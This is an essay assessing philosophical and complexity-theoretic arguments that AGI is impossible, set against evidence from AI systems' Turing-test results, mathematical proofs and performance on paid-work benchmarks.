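Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, doubt that measuring a nervous system more thoroughly would ever allow anyone to build an intelligent one. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and in an essay of October 2026, they argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of whatever produces intelligence. Both are strict materialists, and their argument doesn't depend on brains doing anything uncomputable.

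### Systems that resist modelling

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which explicit equations can capture. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently depending on context, and evolves, so that even its range of possible states keeps changing. They count people and conversations as complex systems. Each remark in a conversation can change what the speakers want and what the next remark will mean. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model no amount of computing power would reproduce the system's behaviour.

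The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity *X* that changes with time, this means that

(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* → ∞,

where E[*X*] is the average over all the runs. Dice are ergodic, since one die thrown a thousand times averages about 3.5, and so do a thousand dice thrown once.

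Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. Someone who starts with £100 is equally likely to have £225, £90, £90 or £36 after two rounds. The average of these is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. In the long run a typical player wins about half the rounds, so their wealth changes by a factor of

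√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 50 pence and only about one in seven is ahead. A few enormous winners account for the average.

Machine learning depends on such averages. A learning program adjusts itself until its average error on a set of training examples is small. Statistical theory guarantees a similarly small error on new examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example is as common as it was in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, and that new examples therefore never come from the old distribution and the guarantee never applies.

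Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a program can work without one. In the gamble, wealth soon moves outside the range seen in earlier rounds, but the rule stays the same. A program that had learned only the average wealth would mislead nearly every player, while one that had learned the two multipliers and the odds could calculate the chance of any result after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this gamble is easy to model and say that real complex systems are not like it. But if the gamble is easy to model, non-ergodicity does not by itself make a system impossible to model. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that real complex systems have too few stable regularities for a model to use.

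The weather is a hard case for this claim, because Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a program trained on about four decades of weather data, beat the leading conventional ten-day forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call this a partial model that works for a limited time. They already accept that such models exist, citing the grammar that language models have learned. This leaves open whether intelligence requires anything better than such a model.

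People often cite a 1989 theorem against Landgrebe and Smith. It shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it covers only fixed functions, whereas a living system's responses keep changing. The first point is correct and important, so the theorem does not settle the question. The second is weaker, because a network's input can include the history of a situation, which lets a fixed function give different responses as circumstances change.

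### Three objections to the argument from universality

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They first object, correctly, that nobody has proved it.

They also object that the principle is useful only to someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover every particle and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody will ever obtain them. But a brain keeps thinking despite thermal noise, so a simulation should not need the exact state either.

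Even with a coarser model, the right equations could be very hard to find. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that complexity may be part of the reason neuroscientists have found few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour. Such a limit would hinder anyone trying to work out how a brain produces behaviour and then build a machine on the same principles. It would matter less to someone who copies the parts of a brain without understanding the whole, or who trains a machine without copying a brain.

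Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, rather than provide a model that could predict an open, changing environment. But a living brain also follows only one trajectory, and a person can predict the environment only roughly. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. A simulated brain that responded as well as the original would therefore be intelligent by their own definition.

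### Impossible, or impossible so far?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, answered the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Rapaport (2023) distinguishes between having no known method for modelling complex systems and there being no possible method. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no method is possible, and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But perpetual motion, unlike AGI, contradicts established laws of physics. They also cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they have no comparable proof of their own.

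Landgrebe and Smith describe in detail how existing methods fail. They also cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which they say rule out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics.

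That would still be a serious obstacle, since nobody can plan a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport's better reply is that AGI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof, but human drivers are nowhere near that reliable. Human ability varies widely, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a balloonist can ignore the individual molecules in the balloon and would only be distracted by information about them. People also have to ignore most things when they think, because someone who tried to consider everything could never act.

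People also build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of such systems include steam engines and computers.

### Does building intelligence require a model of a brain?

One premise of the book is that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. The premise is almost certainly false. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling neurons, and engineers who train a neural network choose its structure and learning method without needing to know how the finished network will work.

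Landgrebe and Smith could give up the premise and keep much of their argument. They regard a trained network as a mathematical model too, a huge and implicit one fitted to past examples. If the world never repeats those examples closely enough, the network should fail whether or not it resembles a brain.

If this argument were right that nothing can become intelligent by learning from the past in a changing world, people could not be intelligent either. A child also learns from a limited sample of past events. Natural selection shaped the child's brain in environments that contained no algebra or traffic lights, and no theorem guaranteed that the brain would cope with them.

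Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a difference between brains and computers that explains why only brains can do this. In the new edition of their book, they say that nobody could ever supply a machine with training data for practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind much of what people do. But a robot can produce its own data by trying things and seeing what happens, much as a toddler does. They also say that they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once somebody has the right model. So they have given no reason to deny that some program would behave as intelligently as a person, and the remaining problem is to find it.

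Evolution also produced brains without equations for them. Animals varied, and those whose designs worked left more descendants. Programmers can vary and select programs in the same way, and programs that evolved in a changing environment would face the same obstacle that animals faced. But life on Earth has had about four billion years and a whole planet to search with, and programmers have far less. Pessimists could therefore argue more carefully that the right program exists but would take too long to find.

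### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that can do it exists. But they say they have proved that no one could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs more than 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second.

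Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution of human behaviour, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of *n* binary digits describes the situation. Dr Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

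Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random would be suitable. The margin ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable and *n* is 100. With a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the program has to choose a suitable behaviour only 5.01 per cent of the time.

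They make the task easier in other ways too. The examples contain no errors, Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and the method does not have to succeed every time. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, building a human-like AI from real data must be at least as hard.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Like most results of this kind, Hirahara's depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption, that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick solution, even for a computer that can make random choices. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1. They know that either some short, fast program gives every string the right label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing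 a coin, and they have to work out which.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, we could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them several times. We could then test each program it produced on fresh examples and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, the method cannot find one. We could therefore quickly tell which case is true. But Hirahara showed that no fast method can do this, so Dr Ingenia cannot have a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

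Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect them to go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could quickly make and assemble all the pieces, they would have a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

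### What the theorem covers

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a gap in this argument (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). The proof assumes that Dr Ingenia's method works on *any* distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples, but human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where people's moves follow the rules of the game. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on the artificial strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. If so, it would not solve Hirahara's problem, and there would be no contradiction.

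To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even show that no program could quickly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

This objection succeeds. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists already believed. Problems that are hard in general often have easy special cases. For example, no known method can quickly decide whether an arbitrary list of logical conditions can all be true together, but known methods can do so when each condition mentions only two variables. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human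 behaviour is one of the hard cases.

The same gap undermines their claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's. Perfect data made Dr Ingenia's task easier, but having to cope with every possible distribution made it harder, and nobody has shown which matters more. Their conclusion that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's very low standard is also hard to believe. A random string of letters is almost never a suitable answer to a question, and chatbots give suitable answers all the time.

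Guerzhoy considers what it would take to repair the proof. A repair would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to address inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method is better than any other, so a method succeeds only when its bias suits the problem. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same small features all over an image. Nobody has proved that no bias could suit human behaviour.

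Another possible repair would use people's ability to carry out algorithms by hand, including ones designed to hide a pattern. Someone with pencil and paper can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure is uninteresting, because an AGI would have to be able to encrypt messages but wouldn't have to guess other people's keys, which people can't do either.

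The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem. Whether learning human behaviour is tractable remains an open mathematical question, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is.

### Can learning systems model whatever nature produces?

Hassabis conjectures that a learning algorithm on a classical (non-quantum) computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, that would settle the question in favour of machine learning. He proposed the conjecture in his Nobel lecture in December 2024 and defended it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He argues that natural things have survived some process of selection. Evolution selected proteins, and erosion and gravity did something similar for mountains and planetary orbits. He infers that such things have a structure a program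 can learn, so the program does not have to search through every possibility. His main evidence is AlphaFold's success with proteins, along with his company's Go programs.

The conjecture is probably false if taken literally. A phone that encrypts messages is a physical object, and cryptographers have good reason to believe that no efficient learner can predict its output without the key. Physicists also believe that some quantum systems produce patterns that classical computers cannot efficiently reproduce. Hassabis accepts that there may be exceptions, such as factoring large numbers, which may have no pattern to learn.

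A narrower version, limited to things that evolution or another natural process has shaped, is more plausible and would probably include human behaviour. But the evidence for it is a list of successes, and researchers choose problems they think they can solve. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over decades. It predicts a protein's final shape without showing how the protein folds, so its success covers only part of what the protein does.

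Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour could be as hard to learn as any pattern a program can produce, while Hassabis expects it to be much easier to learn because it evolved. Hassabis has the better reason, but neither side has proved its view.

### What evolution shows

Human intelligence exists, so some physical process must have produced it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who accepts physicalism but thinks that no physical process could tractably produce beings with human language. The argument for intractability assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Such beings did arise on Earth, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe that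 something so unlikely happened.

There are other ways out of this dilemma. Intractability is about how fast the required computation grows as a problem gets larger, so evolution might have solved one case of a fixed size by brute force over billions of years. Or producing language users may not be intractable, which is the most natural conclusion if there is no proof that it is.

Van Rooij and colleagues could also reply that evolution never solved their problem. Dr Ingenia has to match an existing pattern of human behaviour, whereas evolution only had to produce animals that survived and reproduced. This defends the theorem well but makes it less relevant to AGI, which could do people's intellectual work in ways that no person would.

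#### The effect of selection

We can infer little about how hard intelligence is to produce from the fact that blind evolution produced it, because of a selection effect. Suppose that intelligent life arises on only one planet in 10<sup>30</sup>, and that the universe is big enough for it to happen somewhere. Everyone who wonders how hard it was will live on one of those rare planets. They will find that evolution produced intelligence there, just as they would if it did so almost everywhere.

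In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that some of the evidence escapes the selection effect, because observers could have existed without it. People could have evolved on a planet without clever octopuses, for example. Crows and octopuses solve problems and use tools, and their ancestors separated from those of humans hundreds of millions of years ago. That considerable intelligence evolved several times suggests that it was not a fluke once animals had simple nervous systems. This evidence does not cover the origin of life, the origin of the first nervous systems, or the last step to human language and science, which only one lineage took.

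The selection effect doesn't apply to childhood learning either. Even if the human genome arose by extraordinary luck, billions of children have since learned to talk, nearly all of them within a few years. So a system that starts out in the right way can reliably acquire human abilities by learning from experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer memory. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, but its size suggests that the right starting point need not be enormously complicated.

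Anything that has happened even once is physically possible, so the selection effect does not weaken the possibility argument. It does matter for practical feasibility, mainly for plans to repeat evolution with little guidance. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. Even the lower figure is about 100 billion times the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus cluster in 2025. Engineers can do much better than blind evolution, since they can aim for intelligence directly and copy what already works, but how much better is hard to say and cannot be inferred from the existence of people.

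### Deutsch's missing theory

Deutsch thinks the builders of AGI lack a philosophical theory of how people create explanations. He wrote in 2012 that finding one would take a breakthrough in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge. The new theory would make it possible to tell, without running a program, whether it can create explanations. He thought a single idea might be enough, because whatever gives people this ability must lie in the fairly small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees.

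Deutsch rejects the common belief that people get their theories by extending patterns in what they observe. In the 2012 essay, he recalls that before 2000 he had seen thousands of dates, all in years that began with 19. Extending that pattern would have led him to expect another 19, but the change to 20 did not surprise him, because he knew how calendars work.

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise their guesses. In his 2019 chapter, Deutsch argues that even imitation works this way. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and collect kindling has to guess that the aim is to light a fire, or they will not know which movements to copy. Bayesian updating, a standard method for adjusting one's confidence in each hypothesis as evidence comes in, can help to choose between guesses,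 but Deutsch says it cannot produce new ones.

He also thinks the usual way of building AI leads in the wrong direction. Engineers define a testable goal and train a program to reach it. Chess programs improved because programmers found better ways to confine the search to moves likely to win. An AGI might instead decide to play the most interesting move, invent another game or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that no fixed test can define success for such a program, and that its builders will have to stop training it towards a testable goal.

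He doubts that behaviour is a reliable guide to creative ability, even in people. He argues that our ancestors had this ability for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If he is right, a program could also have it and show little sign of it.

#### Is the theory necessary?

Explanations matter, and the calendar example shows that extending a pattern is not always enough. But Deutsch's claim that builders need a theory first is much less convincing.

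Evolution is again the main difficulty, because it produced thought without a theory of explanation. Deutsch himself calls it the only known case of thought getting started. He objects that evolving an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual world would be deeply immoral because it would involve vast suffering. He adds that nobody knows how to prevent the evolved thinkers from getting stuck in a static culture, as early humans did. These are serious reasons not to try it, but neither shows that it would fail to produce a thinker.

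Evolution also makes it doubtful that training towards a fixed objective must produce a mind with fixed aims. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who write poetry and use contraception. Deutsch could reply that natural selection has no goal and that the environment keeps changing. But engineers can also vary a program's training tasks, so this difference does not show that training must fail.

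He is partly right about new guesses, because Bayesian updating needs a list of hypotheses to start from. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a version whose list contains every possible program, so in principle nobody has to add a new idea. No computer could work through the whole list, so a practical system needs a way to find promising hypotheses quickly. It might learn a way to do this, or it might vary ideas that have worked before. Natural selection also creates new designs by varying old ones, and Popper himself compared the growth of knowledge to it.

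Engineers sometimes build a working machine before anyone has a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how such engines turn heat into work. Newcomen could tell whether his engine worked by checking whether it pumped water. Deutsch thinks the builders of AGI have no such test, but this is truer of his own goal, a free and creative person, than of a machine that can do people's intellectual work. Without a theory of creativity, builders can still check whether a proof is valid, whether a design works, and whether a program has explained something that nobody understood before. If a program trained towards fixed objectives repeatedly produced such explanations, Deutsch would be wrong that its builders needed the theory first.

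## What existing AI systems show about possibility

A working machine can show that something is possible even without a theory of how the machine works. Newcomen's engine drained mines by burning coal, which proved that it could be done. In the same way, if an ordinary computer does something that people said would take a mind, then the laws of physics allow a digital computer to do it, whether or not anyone ever proves the bold thesis or emulates a worm.

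Each success by an AI system shows only one ability, and a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right program yet. Once a machine can do a task, it is also easy to decide that the task never needed intelligence, as many people did with chess. The most useful abilities to check are therefore those that people chose as tests of intelligence before machines had them, such as open conversation, original mathematics and the range of paid work that people do.

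### Conversation

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, interrogators would correctly identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. The prediction came true after seventy-five years. In early 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to spend five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at the same time, and then say which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young introvert who used internet slang. Interrogators took it for the person 73 per cent of the time, so they identified the person correctly only 27 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's remarks back into questions, fooled them 23 per cent of the time, which suggests they were not simply guessing.

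In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take this result as a yes to Turing's question, but it is a yes only to a fairly narrow version of that question. GPT-4.5 passed for human only 36 per cent of the time when it was not told to play a character, so passing depends partly on sounding like a person. Five minutes of small talk also requires little knowledge.

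### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who or what found it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about lists of conditions that each link two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the conditions can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. Khot conjectured that once a few conditions have to fail, it is NP-hard even to tell a list where nearly all the conditions can hold from one where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check. If Khot was right, there is also a limit on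 how well we can divide a network into two groups so as to cut as many connections as possible. A known method always cuts at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and guaranteeing any more would be NP-hard.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, passes on the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She complained that the paper was horribly written, but said that it invented a "completely new bizarre code". (A code, here, is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few random checks will expose errors.)

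A proof that appeared in November concerns two numbers that mathematicians calculate from a square grid. If the rows of the grid are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids work similarly, with one product for each way of choosing a single entry from every row and column. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible. For a 100 × 100 grid, the determinant takes under a million arithmetical operations, while the best known methods for the permanent take around 10<sup>30</sup>.

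In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no clever method would ever close this gap, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof, calculating the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid takes at least

2<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

additions and multiplications, for some constant *c*. Any fixed power *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals 2<sup>*k* log *n*</sup>, and (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually outgrows *k* log *n* however large *k* is, so no method can finish within a fixed power of *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that computer scientists had long considered this conjecture a warm-up for P ≠ NP, which remains unproved.

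The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the three. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it using the number of primes up to *n*. If every whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, there would be about 37,607,950,000 primes up to a trillion. There are actually 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*n*, which for a trillion is a million.

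On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, and used two independent tools to check that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one. They then ran the proof through several checking programs written in different programming languages. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result.

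thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who says this problem had been the obvious warning sign for three decades. Because people had named it in advance, it is harder to object, as sceptics could about earlier successes, that AI had solved a famous problem that happened to suit it.

### Paid work

AI agents have also been tested on paid work, which is less clearly defined than proving a theorem. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) launched the *Remote Labor Index* with 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November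 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent at high effort, compared with about 21 per cent each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even the system with the best of these scores fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. AI agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the success rate on all their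 work would probably be lower.

### Did the systems already know the answers?

Language models learn from much of the internet, which may include a test's questions and answers. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this contamination makes high scores poor evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software for models to repair. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official repairs from memory. Leading models scored above 70 per cent on this test but about 23 per cent on a newer one that included private code. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test was also harder, so contamination explains only some of the gap.

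OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly count these flaws against the benchmark, but a test that rejects correct answers understates a model's ability.

Other contamination is harder to detect. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked commercial models to guess it. Some models could, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one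 once people aim for it.

They are right to distrust these scores, but the objection doesn't apply to a proof of an open problem, because there is no answer to leak. But the problem has to be open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers.

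Nothing similar could have happened with the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. One of them, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had privately circulated a different approach for months, but his draft of more than 900 pages still has gaps, so it could not have supplied a finished proof.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of words and symbols that were absent from their training. A new proof is such a sequence, so the prediction is false as stated. They could reply that their objection applies to complex systems, and that mathematics is a logic system, which computers can handle. The Remote Labor Index is a better test of that position, because its projects come from real clients and its creators keep nearly all of them private. Companies may well have trained their models on similar work. But a person who practises on old projects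 and then succeeds on new ones has learned something, and it would be odd to judge a machine differently.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks neither show that a system lacks an ability nor prove their claim that AGI is impossible.

### Does AI mathematics lack judgement?

The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarises a more specific criticism made in August 2026 by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998. He considered the results extraordinarily impressive, but observed that the strongest were mostly disproofs. Disproving a general claim requires only one case where it fails, and a machine with a lot of knowledge that can make an enormous number of guesses is well suited to finding one.

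Gowers thinks the models lack a "nose", the sense of whether an approach is making progress. Mathematicians need this sense because they cannot try everything. When he worked on open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its replies often claimed to reduce the question to a narrower one, but after five such reductions he could see no progress. He suspects this is partly because published papers leave out the dead ends, so a model has almost no record of what people abandoned or why.

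His observation about disproofs was out of date by the end of November. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are both general claims, about every zero of a certain function and about every possible way of calculating the permanent. His point about judgement has held up better. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the company tried about 4,000 problems for its October release and produced 722 manuscripts. Most of the attempts apparently came to nothing, so the system seems to have weak judgement but can keep making a great many attempts.

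Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step. There are then 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of computing for each solution it found, so it must have had some ability to recognize hopeless paths and ignore nearly all of them.

Gowers also named a result that would change his mind, a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. In the card game Set, each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. A player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without forming a set. The cap-set problem asks how this maximum grows with the number of features, *n*. Before 2016 mathematicians could prove only that it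 was slightly smaller than the total number of cards, 3<sup>*n*</sup>. They then proved in a few pages of algebra that it was at most about 2.76<sup>*n*</sup>, using a method Gowers had never thought of trying.

Moshkovitz's reaction makes the Unique Games proof a good candidate for this test. It is hard to be sure, because mathematicians can only judge how surprising an idea is once they understand it, and when Aaronson wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of the October proofs.

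### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. But a pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic, so surprise is weak evidence of originality.

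The recent proofs are a better answer. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, so nobody there could have ordered the model to take the necessary steps. For most problems in that release, the company used a single standard prompt that contained no mathematics and ordered the model to provide a full solution even if the problem was open.

The Riemann proof is a less clear case because Alpöge contributed a good deal. By his account, he set out to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards the right version of the problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him, and he singles out its suggestion to apply a standard construction called a theta lift about √*X* times in a row when dealing with primes up to *X*. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI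 horse" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

In November, the researchers Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The time it takes is proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had an equally fast method that relied on random choices, but for decades they had wanted one that did not. Aaronson quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to check and simplify the proof.

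Crediting the models' originality to the people whose writing they learned from would also require crediting teachers with the original work of every mathematician who went to school. Turing argued that a person's original work may also have grown from what teachers taught them.

Lovelace's objection still holds in one respect, because people chose the problems. Khot, Valiant and Riemann saw that certain questions were worth asking, and the models answered them. Choosing fruitful questions is a large part of original research, and proofs of other people's conjectures are no evidence that a machine can make that choice.

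### Proofs and explanations

Deutsch, who thinks the builders of AGI lack a theory of creativity, would ask whether these systems create explanations. A proof can show that something is true without explaining why. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said of the Riemann proof that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all".

That may change as people work through it. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Others have cut the Lean version from 17 million lines to 300,000, and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

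An earlier result comes closer to what Deutsch wants. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. Quanta Magazine calls the work innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. They could hardly have improved on it without understanding why it worked, so the model evidently produced an idea that people could understand and use.

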